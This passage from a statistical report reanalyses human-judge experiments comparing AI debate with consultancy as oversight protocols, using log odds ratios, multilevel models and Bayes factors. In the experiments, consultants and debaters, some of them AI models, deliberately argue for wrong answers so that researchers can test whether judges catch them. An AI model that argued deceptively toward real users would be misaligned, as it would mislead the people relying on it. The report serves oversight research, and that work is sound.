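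Keeping accuracy is also practical, because the human studies report how many judgments were correct and few report the probabilities needed for the logarithmic score. Accuracy against a 50/50 consultant is a reasonable measure of whether a protocol gives the truth an advantage, which matters if the judge's decisions will be used to train a model. It does not measure whether debate would help someone who already has a fairly reliable assistant.

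### Percentage points or odds

Khan et al. and Rahman et al. found almost the same difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, 9.8 and 10.0 percentage points. But accuracy rose from 78% with consultancy to 88% with debate in Khan et al., which is 45% fewer errors, and from 60% to 70% in Rahman et al., which is 25% fewer. The log odds ratios are 0.72 and 0.44, so the effect in Khan et al. is considerably larger on that scale.

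A difference in percentage points, or risk difference, is easy to understand and is what someone deciding whether to pay for a second debater needs to know. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so judges who are already right 95% of the time cannot gain ten points, and the benefit of debate in points can't be the same in every study. The log odds ratio has no such limit. A log odds ratio of 0.44 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 50% to 61%, or from 90% to 93%.

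The log odds ratio puts the ceiling on accuracy at 100%, but the real ceiling may be lower. Michael and colleagues asked debaters whether the official answers were correct, and estimated from their replies that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. The log odds ratio also shrinks when a study mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose debate has a log odds ratio of 1 on both kinds, raising accuracy from 90% to 96% on the easy ones and from 30% to 54% on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and the log odds ratio calculated from the totals is only 0.69. Two studies with different mixes of questions could therefore report different values even if debate worked equally well on every question.

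The log odds ratio is still the better scale for pooling, because accuracy after consultancy ranges from 49% to 80% in the larger experiments. Readers can convert a pooled result back into percentage points for any starting accuracy.

### The effects on one scale

In Michael and colleagues' human sessions, judges were right 130 times and wrong 24 times after debate, and right 71 times and wrong 25 times after consultancy. This gives:

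log odds ratio = ln(130/24) − ln(71/25) = 0.65

standard error = √(1/130 + 1/24 + 1/71 + 1/25) = 0.32

The other rows of the table come from the counts in the previous section in the same way (own calculations). Positive values favour debate.

| Experiment | Difference in points | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human sessions | 10.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI sessions | −2.1 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
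| Khan and colleagues, final test | 9.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| New York University, both pilots | −15.0 | −1.56 | 1.17 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10.0 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | 8.9 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The two New York University pilots share a row because judges made no mistakes after consultancy in the first, so the formula would divide by zero if applied to that pilot on its own. Their combined standard error is still so large that they will barely affect a pooled estimate.

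Most of the other standard errors are probably too small, because the same people made many of the judgments. The last row doesn't have this problem.

The row for Rahman and colleagues may also be too favourable to debate. The abstract of their final conference paper reports a 4–10% advantage for debate across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The 10% is the COVID-19 result, which suggests a much smaller advantage on climate claims. The abstract gives no counts, so the table covers only the COVID-19 claims.

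### Unequal starting points

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group. The table uses final accuracy, which ignores this gap and so probably understates the benefit of debate. The difference in improvement, 19 points with a standard error of 8.8, probably overstates the benefit, because if the debate group started low partly by bad luck, some of its members would have moved towards the right answer whatever they read.

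A compromise is to compare people who started from the same answer, which the published numbers of switches make possible (own calculations):

| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Weighting both groups to the same mix of first answers gives 60% accuracy after debate and 48% after consultancy. The adjusted difference is 12 points, or a log odds ratio of about 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.28. This assumes that the groups were otherwise alike, which is uncertain because the paper describes the conditions as separate experiments and average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. The unadjusted log odds ratio of 0.36 is more comparable with the other rows, which also use final accuracy, but a pooled estimate should be recalculated with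 0.49 as a check.

The breakdown also shows that debate's advantage came from people who started out right. Of these, 44% abandoned the right answer after consultancy, compared with 11% after debate. People who started out wrong were no more likely to be corrected by a debate than by a consultant. Rahman and colleagues saw something similar in judges with mainstream views, who gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Much of debate's measured benefit may therefore be protection from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, in which case the benefit would be smaller with a more reliable consultant.

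### Linking studies that used different baselines

Network meta-analysis combines studies with different baselines without averaging unlike quantities. Suppose one study finds that debate beats consultancy by 0.5 on the log odds scale, and another finds that unaided judgment beats consultancy by 0.2. Subtracting the second result from the first gives an indirect estimate that debate beats unaided judgment by 0.3. If each study has a standard error of 0.3, the indirect estimate has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, because it includes the uncertainty of both. With more studies, the method combines all the direct and indirect estimates for each pair of protocols.

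The method assumes transitivity, which means that the studies could have exchanged arms without changing the results. The shared baseline must be the same in each study, and the studies must not differ in any other way that changes how well a protocol works.

The reading experiments show how an indirect comparison can fail. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, judges with arguments did slightly worse than judges without them, with a log odds ratio of about −0.18. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 0.72 on the same scale. Linking the two results through debate implies that consultancy is worse than unaided judgment by 0.90. But Khan and colleagues' own figures, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help, imply that consultancy is better by 0.87 (own calculations). The indirect estimate has the wrong sign because "unaided" judges had the whole story in one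 experiment and none of it in the other.

Consultancy also varies, since the consultant in Michael and colleagues' sessions was sometimes a skilled human liar and sometimes an AI that lied badly. It is still easier to defend as a shared baseline than unaided judgment, because the rules were similar across studies and the consultant in each argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

Debate against open consultancy is the comparison that matters most for ordinary use, but there is almost no human data from which to build a network for it. Recchia and colleagues' first study provides one link, using a one-turn debate and a model from 2023. No human experiment covered here compares open consultancy with ordinary consultancy, in which the consultant is wrong half the time. An indirect estimate would therefore have to rely on language-model judges or on reweighted results like those for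 Rahman and colleagues. Only the direct comparison between debate and ordinary consultancy has enough human studies to pool.

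## The posterior from a single study

The human sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment are a good first case because the counts are exact and the published result is only just significant. Judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. Except where a sentence credits a study, the calculations in this section were done for this report from the counts recovered earlier.

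### From counts to a probability

Judges' true accuracy after debate, *p*, could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A uniform prior treats all of those values as equally likely. The likelihood of 130 right judgments and 24 wrong ones is proportional to

*p*<sup>130</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup>

Multiplying this by a flat prior leaves its shape unchanged, so the posterior has the same shape. It is a beta distribution, written Beta(131, 25), where each number is one more than the corresponding count. By the same reasoning, the posterior for consultancy is Beta(72, 26). The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its standard deviation is the square root of mean × (1 − mean)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

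| Protocol | Posterior | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Beta(131, 25) | 84.0% | 2.9 points | 78% to 89% |
| Consultancy | Beta(72, 26) | 73.5% | 4.4 points | 64% to 82% |

The difference between the two accuracies has a mean of 10.5 points and a standard deviation of √(2.9² + 4.4²) = 5.3 points. Its 95% credible interval runs from just above zero to about 21 points, and the probability that debate is better is about 98%.

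Using the difference matters in this calculation. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes the same kind of posterior for scoring language models, recommends declaring a difference only when the two intervals do not overlap. Here they overlap between 78% and 82%, so that rule would leave the matter undecided despite the 98% probability. The intervals overlap because the higher accuracy could be near the bottom of its range and the lower accuracy near the top of its own, but both are unlikely at once. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the statistics package evalstats, recommends putting the interval on the difference instead.

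Michael and colleagues reported p = 0.04 for the same data. The posterior probability that debate is no better than consultancy is 2.2%, not the 4% that a reader could mistakenly take from the p-value. It is almost exactly half the unrounded p-value of 0.043 because, with flat priors and moderately large counts, the posterior probability that an effect has the opposite sign is usually close to half the two-sided p-value. The Bayesian calculation therefore adds no evidence, but it does avoid the sharp cutoff at 0.05. One more wrong judgment would have made the result non-significant, but it would have lowered the probability that debate is better only from 97.8% to 97.0%.

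The posterior also gives the probability that the gain is large enough to matter. Suppose the smallest effect of interest is five points, meaning that a smaller gain would not justify adding a second debater. The probability that debate gains more than five points is 85%. The probability that it gains more than ten points, the figure readers of the paper are likely to remember, is only 53%.

### A more sceptical prior

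Independent uniform priors from 0 to 100% on the two accuracies imply a 0.8² = 64% probability that they differ by more than 20 points, so these priors are less neutral than they look. Few people who have read about these experiments would expect such a large difference to be that likely. Judges who do well after debate should also do fairly well after consultancy, since they are the same kind of people answering the same kind of question.

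*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to Bayesian statistics for AI evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute. It argues that a uniform prior is often hard to defend because researchers usually know something about how difficult a task is. It recommends choosing mildly informative priors and checking what results they imply before using them. It also answers the complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that others can criticize a stated prior.

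A prior on the log odds ratio avoids treating the two accuracies as unrelated. The normal prior used for the invented experiments, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, is moderately sceptical. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 makes it much more sceptical. Under this narrower prior, if accuracy after consultancy is 74%, accuracy after debate has a 95% probability of being between 63% and 82%. Someone who finds the two null results from Parrish and colleagues persuasive might reasonably use the narrower prior.

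The study's log odds ratio is 0.65, with a standard error of 0.32. Its weight is 1/0.32² = 9.7, using the unrounded standard error, and the sceptical prior's weight is 1/0.25² = 16. The posterior mean is 0.65 × 9.7/25.7 = 0.24, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√25.7 = 0.20. With consultancy held at 74%, the best estimate of the gain falls to 4.4 points.

| Prior | Best estimate of the gain | Probability that debate is better | Probability of a gain above 5 points |
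|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each accuracy | 10.5 points | 98% | 85% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 7.8 points | 95% | 74% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.25 | 4.4 points | 89% | 43% |

The direction of the effect depends little on the choice of prior, but the estimated size depends on it much more. A sceptic would still think it more likely than not that debate gains less than five points. Any prior centred on zero with a standard deviation below about 0.46 leaves the probability that debate is better under 95%. This dependence on the prior is uncomfortably large for a study that took most of a year, and the p-value does not show it.

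### Ten judgments per arm

The beta calculation works even when a study is very small and one arm has no wrong judgments, as in the first of the New York University coding pilots reported in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 10 of 10 consultancies, so uniform priors give posteriors of Beta(9, 3) and Beta(11, 1), and an 11% probability that debate is better. The second pilot gives 29%, and the two pilots together give 9%.

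The probability that debate is better depends mostly on the choice of prior. The 9% figure would be fairly strong evidence against debate, but a more realistic prior gives a much weaker result. The probability falls from 50% to 30% under the moderate prior and only to 39% under the sceptical one. On the log odds scale, the two pilots together have a weight of only 0.73, against 4 for the moderate prior and 16 for the sceptical one. They reduce the moderate prior's standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.46.

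Even this overstates how much we can learn from the pilots. Each used only four questions, and both wrong debate judgments in the first pilot were on the same question. The write-up says the result should not count against debate. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second, and neither argued competently enough for wrong answers. Judges don't need an opposing debater to catch a consultant who lies badly. One consultant defended a wrong answer by claiming that a piece of code had an "abstract evaluative condition".

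Some statisticians prefer not to report statistics for samples this small. The evalstats package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports none for fewer than 15 data points, so it would report none for any arm of either pilot. A Bayesian model gives an answer at any sample size, which is safe only if the prior appears next to the posterior, so that readers can see how little the data changed it.

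### When the same people judge repeatedly

So far every judgment has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But some judges are more careful than others, and ten judgments by one careful person tell us less about people in general than ten judgments by ten people. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of judgments per judge, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two judgments by the same judge tend to be. ρ is zero if all judges are equally good, and one if each judge is either always right or always wrong. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

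Rahman and colleagues' study averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per judge but reports no intraclass correlation. Two other studies suggest a range. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.29 on the log odds scale. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an older dataset in which 1,621 people answered questions, some with advice from an AI they couldn't talk to. Among those with advice, the standard deviation was between 0.73 and 0.90, depending on the task. For judges who are right about 65% of the time, the intraclass correlation would be roughly 0.02 based on Recchia and colleagues' figure and 0.12 based on Riedl and Weidmann's.

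| Intraclass correlation | Design effect (debate, consultancy) | Effective sample (debate, consultancy) | 95% interval for debate's gain | Probability of a gain above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 448, 448 | 4 to 16 points | 94% |
| 0.02 | 1.16, 1.11 | 388, 403 | 3 to 17 points | 93% |
| 0.12 | 1.94, 1.67 | 231, 268 | 2 to 18 points | 88% |

The larger correlation cuts the effective number of debates by almost half, but with flat priors the probability that debate is better stays at 99% or above in every row. Correlation therefore does little to weaken Rahman and colleagues' result on COVID-19 claims.

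The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that everyone judged the same number of sessions, and an uneven split makes the design effect larger. It also assumes that the two arms had different judges, but many of Rahman and colleagues' participants judged both debates and consultancies. A careful judge raises accuracy in both arms, so part of the variation between judges cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other. The last row is therefore probably too pessimistic.

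Michael and colleagues' result is less robust. If all 19 participants had judged equal shares of the human sessions, the smaller correlation would lower the probability that debate is better from 98% to 97%, and the larger would lower it to 94%. Combining the larger correlation with the sceptical prior lowers it to 79%.

### A model with judges and questions

The design effect handles one kind of repetition, but these experiments have two. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions covered 121 claims, an average of 7.4 sessions per claim. Michael and colleagues held several debates on some questions and drew several questions from each story. A hard question pulls down everyone who answers it, just as a careless judge pulls down every question they answer. A multilevel logistic model includes both:

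logit(*p*) = α + β × debate + *u*<sub>judge</sub> + *v*<sub>question</sub>

*u*<sub>judge</sub> ~ Normal(0, σ<sub>u</sub>)

*v*<sub>question</sub> ~ Normal(0, σ<sub>v</sub>)

The left side is the log odds that a given judge gets a given question right. The variable "debate" is 1 after a debate and 0 after a consultancy, so β is the log odds ratio for debate. Each judge has an adjustment *u*, positive for good judges, and each question has an adjustment *v*, positive for easy questions. The model estimates the adjustments together with their standard deviations, σ<sub>u</sub> and σ<sub>v</sub>. A Bayesian version adds priors for α, β and the two standard deviations.

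β compares the same judge on the same question, so it is somewhat larger than a log odds ratio calculated from totals, which mix easy and hard questions. If judges and questions varied as much as they did in Recchia and colleagues' study, Rahman and colleagues' log odds ratio of 0.44 would correspond to a β of about 0.50. Estimates need to be of the same kind before they are pooled.

Rahman and colleagues fit logistic models with an adjustment for each participant, mainly to test whether people's prior beliefs changed their accuracy. These models had no adjustment for the claim, so they treated seven judgments of one difficult claim as if they concerned seven different claims.

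Recchia and colleagues included both participant and question effects, which makes their second study the best available evidence on which matters more. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.29 for participants and 0.85 for questions. The odds of a correct answer were 1.3 times the average for a participant one standard deviation better than average, and 2.3 times the average for a question one standard deviation easier than average. The variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between participants.

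These numbers come from a model that predicted the log odds a participant assigned to the right answer, not whether the participant was right. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer, which was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. This may explain much of the variation between questions, since a confident wrong answer makes a question hard for nearly everybody. The participants were freelancers who had already completed a miniature version of the task, so they may have been more alike than a random group of people. Riedl and Weidmann found larger differences between people, so it isn't safe to assume that differences between judges are always small.

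Still, it seems right that adding judges to a study with few questions soon stops helping. Suppose debate's advantage varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log odds scale. That figure is invented, because neither Rahman and colleagues' models nor Recchia and colleagues' include such a term. An average over *k* questions then has an extra standard error of 0.5/√*k*, however many judges answer each one. With the 47 questions in Khan and colleagues' final test, this is 0.07, which would raise their overall standard error only from 0.18 to 0.19. With the four questions in a New York University pilot, it is 0.25.

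Whether to count this extra uncertainty depends on the claim. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the population of similar questions, which always has the wider interval. Someone deciding whether to use debate needs the population estimate, because the questions they care about won't be the ones in the experiment.

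Treating a study's questions as a sample from a larger population can change its conclusions. In the dataset with one-way AI advice that Riedl and Weidmann analyzed, people and AI together had seemed to do better than either alone on three tasks. When they treated the questions this way, the result held on the two classification tasks but not on the logical reasoning task.

Their analysis also suggests adding a term to the simple model. People differed both in how good their judgment was and in how readily they went along with the AI (standard deviation 0.45 to 0.73). In a consultancy, a trusting judge does well with honest consultants and badly with dishonest ones, and a single adjustment for that judge's ability would average the two. The model should therefore let each judge respond differently depending on whether the consultant is right.

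### Two judges with perfect records

Michael and colleagues mention that their two best judges together judged 36 human debates, almost a quarter of the total, and were right in all of them. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 79.7%. If the consultancy figures stay the same, excluding the two best judges reduces debate's lead from 10.5 percentage points to 5.7 and the probability that debate is better from 98% to 84%.

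Excluding the two unusually good judges' debates but keeping their consultancies biases the comparison against debate, so this check does not show that the headline result depends on those judges. A fair check must also exclude the consultancies they judged, but the paper does not report the number or outcomes of those consultancies.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much this matters. If the two judged the same share of consultancies as of debates, they would have judged about 22 of the 96. If they were right in all 22, the other judges were right in 49 of 74, and debate's lead would grow to 13 points, with a 98% probability that debate is better. If they were right in 16 of the 22, which is about the average rate, the lead would be 5 points and the probability 81%. Michael and colleagues released their data, so the assumed numbers could be replaced with actual counts from the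 individual records. It would be most informative to leave out each judge in turn, because excluding only the best judges selects them by their results and biases the comparison.

A less drastic option is a multilevel model, which keeps the two judges with perfect scores but estimates their accuracy at below 100%. Suppose each judged 18 debates. If every judge's true accuracy were 84%, a particular judge would get all 18 right about 5% of the time. A perfect record is therefore some evidence of skill, but with up to 19 judges, luck could explain part of it. The model estimates each judge's accuracy partly from that judge's own record and partly from everyone else's, which is called partial pooling. For a judge with 18 out of 18, the estimate is 89% if the intraclass correlation is 0.02 and 95% if it is 0.12, because the model gives more weight to individual records when judges differ more.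 The same method can pool whole studies, with each study taking the place of a judge.

### A trial with biology novices

Related research already uses models like this. *LearnLM* (2024), Google's evaluation of an AI tutor, used hierarchical Bayesian regressions because the same people rated each system several times. A laboratory trial whose main results were all non-significant is a closer precedent for the debate experiments.

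*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models and 5 of the 76 without completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either, although the group with language models did better on four of the five. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, which 68.8% completed with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059).

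Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks rather than judging each p-value separately, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that language models made no difference. Two of the models used totals for each task, and two used individual participants' results with an adjustment for each person's skill. Within each pair, one model estimated the effect separately for each task and the other partially pooled it across tasks. The researchers compared how well the models predicted results left out of the fitting, and chose the one with participant adjustments and partial pooling.

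For the three central tasks, this Bayesian model estimated that language models multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For new people attempting a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

This is a better summary than five non-significant results because it shows that a benefit is likely, harm is still possible, and a threefold improvement is unlikely. The last point is probably the most useful to someone worried about biological weapons. The debate studies could report their results in the same form, with judges in place of participants and questions in place of tasks.

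There are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, Hong and colleagues describe the analysis as post hoc, meaning they planned it after seeing the data, when low completion rates had left the originally planned tests with little power. Second, five tasks give little information about how much an effect varies between tasks, so the prior for that variation must have had some influence on the prediction for a new one. They did find that the other three models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though the estimates for individual tasks differed.

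### HiBayES and its default priors

HiBayES provides the most complete instructions for this kind of analysis and comes with free software. Luettgau and colleagues wrote it for tests of AI models, where answers are grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. They argue that hierarchical models remain usable with fewer than 20 data points per group, where methods based on large-sample approximations become unreliable. This makes HiBayES attractive for small human studies, although none of their examples has human judges.

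In the simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model is

correct<sub>*j*</sub> ~ Binomial(*n*<sub>*j*</sub>, *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)

logit(*p*<sub>*j*</sub>) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

where *j* is the domain, μ is the average across domains on the log odds scale, and σ is how much domains differ. The estimated accuracy was 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A simple average over all the answers would be close to the reasoning score, because there were five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance falls midway between the two domains.

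Copying this model for a debate study would be risky because of its prior for σ. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, yet their two domains differ by 1.8 on the log odds scale. Their thousands of answers easily outweigh the prior, but ten judgments per group would not. If σ were 0.1 and accuracy about 80%, a group's own results would have a weight of under 2% in its estimate and the overall average would supply the rest, so groups that really differed would look nearly identical. Luettgau and colleagues use wider priors in some of their other examples, and anyone adapting the software to human judges should do the same.

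A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. Stability is useful in a small study, but a tight prior also produces stable estimates, even when they are wrong. Refitting with a wider prior is a useful check before relying on that stability.

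HiBayES also counts two systems as performing equally well if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This does not work for small samples. Suppose judges are right in 7 of 10 debates and 700 of 1,000 consultancies. With uniform priors, the interval for debate runs from 39% to 89% and the interval for consultancy from 67% to 73%. Under the rule, the protocols would count as equivalent, even though ten debates are too few to rule out a gain or loss of 15 points. To support a claim of no effect, a study needs either a narrow interval for the difference or a Bayes factor that favours the claim.

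## Bayes factors for the claim that a protocol has no effect

The Bayes factor for "no effect" is the probability of the data if the log odds ratio is exactly zero, divided by their probability if it is not. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the idea to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to quantify the evidence for a scientific theory. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as probable if the protocol has no effect as if it has one. Someone who started with even odds would then give "no effect" a probability of 75%.

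The probability of the data if there is an effect is harder to calculate, because an effect can have any size and each size gives the data a different probability. The **marginal likelihood** is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how plausible each size was before the study. The hypothesis of no effect allows only an effect size of zero, so its marginal likelihood is the probability of the data at that size.

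*A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) gives the usual verbal labels for Bayes factors. A factor below about 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 10 is substantial evidence, 10 to 100 is strong, and anything higher is decisive. The Bayes factors below are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

### The AI debaters of 2023

Michael and colleagues' AI sessions gave a log odds ratio of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.39. If debate has no effect, estimates from such an experiment follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.39. Now suppose debate has an effect, whose prior is a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimates then vary because of both the unknown effect and sampling error, so their standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.39²) = 0.63. At the observed value of −0.13, the first curve has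 a height of 0.97 and the second a height of 0.62. The Bayes factor is 0.97/0.62, or about 1.6 in favour of no effect.

In general, for an estimate *d* with standard error *s*, and a prior standard deviation of *w*:

Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + *w*²/*s*²) × exp(−½ × (*d*/*s*)² × *w*²/(*w*² + *s*²))

The square root term penalizes the alternative for spreading its predictions over many effect sizes. The exponential term shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero.

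With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the factor is 2.6. Starting from even odds, the probability of no effect rises to 61% with the narrower prior and 73% with the wider one. Both results give only weak support to the claim that debate and consultancy work equally well with AI debaters. This experiment could hardly have produced stronger support, because the factor with the narrower prior would have been only 1.6 even if the two accuracies had been identical. With judges who are right 80% of the time and no observed difference, it takes about 400 independent judgments in each arm to reach a factor of 3, and about 5,000 to reach 10.

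Michael and colleagues suggest that they found no difference because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or because they had not worked hard enough on its prompts. Both suggestions may be right, but the data are too weak for the lack of a difference to need explaining.

The **Savage–Dickey ratio** is another way to calculate the same Bayes factor. It is the height of the posterior at zero divided by the height of the prior at zero. Here that is 1.26/0.80, which is again 1.6, so the data made zero somewhat more plausible. *Bayesian hypothesis testing for psychologists* (Wagenmakers, Lodewyckx and colleagues, 2010) is a tutorial on the method, which works when the hypotheses differ only in whether one parameter is fixed.

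The ratio is most useful for the multilevel model with judges and questions, where the formula above is no longer exact. Software that fits this model produces thousands of posterior draws of β, the effect of debate, and the analyst only has to estimate their density at zero. *Reliability, bias, and computational cost of estimating the Bayes factor* recommends calculating the prior's density at zero exactly wherever possible, because some software also estimates it from random draws, which adds a second source of error.

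### A more informative null

Recchia and colleagues' second study gives a more informative null result. Participants checked GPT-4's answers with or without research guidelines written by GPT-4, and their accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without (p = 0.19). If the 106 participants were split evenly, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about one percentage point for the difference. Together with the p-value, this implies a difference of about −1.3 points before rounding.

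Recchia and colleagues chose their sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about 8%, or four more correct answers out of 48. The natural alternative hypothesis is therefore that the guidelines help by up to roughly that amount. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, recommends a half-normal prior for such cases. This is the right half of a normal curve centred on zero, so it rules out harm and makes small benefits more plausible than large ones. Its scale is the effect size that the theory predicts.

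The Bayes factor for a half-normal prior is the factor for the full normal prior divided by twice the posterior probability, under the full prior, that the effect is positive. With a prior scale of 4 points, the full normal factor is 1.86 and the probability of a positive effect is 10.4%, so the half-normal factor is 1.86/0.207 ≈ 9. With a scale of 8 points, it is 18. If the guidelines help at all, there is a 95% probability, using the prior scale of 4 points, that the gain is below 1.3 points.

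This is fairly strong evidence against a useful benefit, with three qualifications.

- The evidence is against a benefit. If the alternative also allows for harm, the factors drop to 1.9 and 3.5. One of the study's secondary analyses, which used the probabilities that participants gave, found that the guidelines group improved significantly less than the other group.
- Most of the evidence comes from the first of two waves. In that wave, 67 people took part and those with guidelines did significantly worse, which gives a factor of about 11 against a benefit with the 4-point scale. The second wave had 39 people, revised instructions and a bonus for each correct answer. Its factor is only 1.5, so someone who thinks that only the second wave was a fair test has learned little about small benefits.
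- The standard error covers differences between people but not between questions. Doubling it to allow for a limited set of questions would reduce the factors from 9 and 18 to about 3 and 6.

Recchia and colleagues themselves write that their null results say little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

Published null results in medicine differ just as much in how strongly they support no effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All of them favoured no effect, only three of them weakly. The p-values explained just 8% of the variation in the strength of the evidence. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* examined 55 non-significant results from 12 addiction studies and found that 76%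 of the Bayes factors were between ⅓ and 3, so the data did not clearly favour either hypothesis. The Bayes factor for Michael and colleagues' AI sessions is also in this range.

### What p = 0.04 is worth

Michael and colleagues' human sessions produced the best-known positive result with human debaters, a log odds ratio of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.32. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect is 2.3 if the prior standard deviation is 0.5 and 1.9 if it is 1. Both values fall in the range usually labelled "not worth more than a bare mention".

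The choice of prior does not explain the low Bayes factor. No normal prior centred on zero can give more than 2.3, and even the most favourable alternative, one that predicted the observed log odds ratio exactly, would give only 7.5. The paper also reports a check that allows for differences in skill between judges, which found p = 0.0487. For that result, a normal prior centred on zero can give at most about 2.1.

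Because the theory behind debate predicts a benefit, one could fairly use half-normal priors, which rule out harm. The factors then rise to 4.3 and 3.7, which count as substantial evidence. This agrees with Dienes's observation that p = 0.05 corresponds to a factor of about 3 when the effect is roughly as large as expected. Whether to use a one-sided prior depends on how plausible it is that debate does harm. Two persuasive opponents could confuse a judge, and judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments did slightly worse with arguments than without them. A prior that rules out harm therefore seems too favorable to debate.

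The larger studies provide much stronger evidence. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and independent judgments, the Bayes factor for an effect is about 400 in Khan and colleagues' final test and 27 in Rahman and colleagues' study. But the 27 falls to about 4 if judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.12, the larger estimate in the previous section, even though that correlation hardly changes the probability that debate is better. Bayes factors depend on the far tail of the curve for no effect, so an error in the standard error changes them much more than it changes posterior probabilities.

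### Does debate "not help"?

The titles of Parrish and colleagues' two papers say that debate does not help people answer hard reading questions. Neither paper reports a standard error for the effect of the arguments, so a Bayes factor for that claim needs assumptions.

This calculation assumes 300 independent judgments in each arm of the two-turn experiment, which fits the percentages Parrish and colleagues report, though larger totals would fit too. The fall in accuracy from 81% to 78% after the rebuttals gives a log odds ratio of −0.21 with a standard error of 0.21. Against a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, the Bayes factor is 4.6 in favour of no effect. The judgments came from at most 16 people, so the true standard error may be larger. If it is 0.3, the Bayes factor is about 3.

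The single-turn experiment is more informative. An appendix gives accuracy for three groups of questions, sorted by how Parrish and colleagues chose the wrong answer:

| How the wrong answer was chosen | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| It fooled readers in a hurry | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the full story found it the best distractor | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 71.7% |

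Judges did worse with arguments in every row. About half the questions belong in the last row, so the overall loss must be between 2 and 3 points. With about 4,400 independent judgments per condition, the standard error would be about one point. With a half-normal prior with a scale of 4 points, the Bayes factor against a benefit would then be between 13 and 17. If the standard error were twice as large because the same workers answered many questions, the factor would still be between 4 and 5.

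The titles' claims are therefore reasonably well supported for judges who can search the story and already have the best extracts from it. "Doesn't help" is more accurate than "has no effect", because if the judgments are treated as independent, the single-turn data fit a small harmful effect better than no effect. The experiments provide much less evidence about judges who cannot see the source, and the single-turn paper says that its results are not strong evidence against debate in general.

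### Why the prior matters so much

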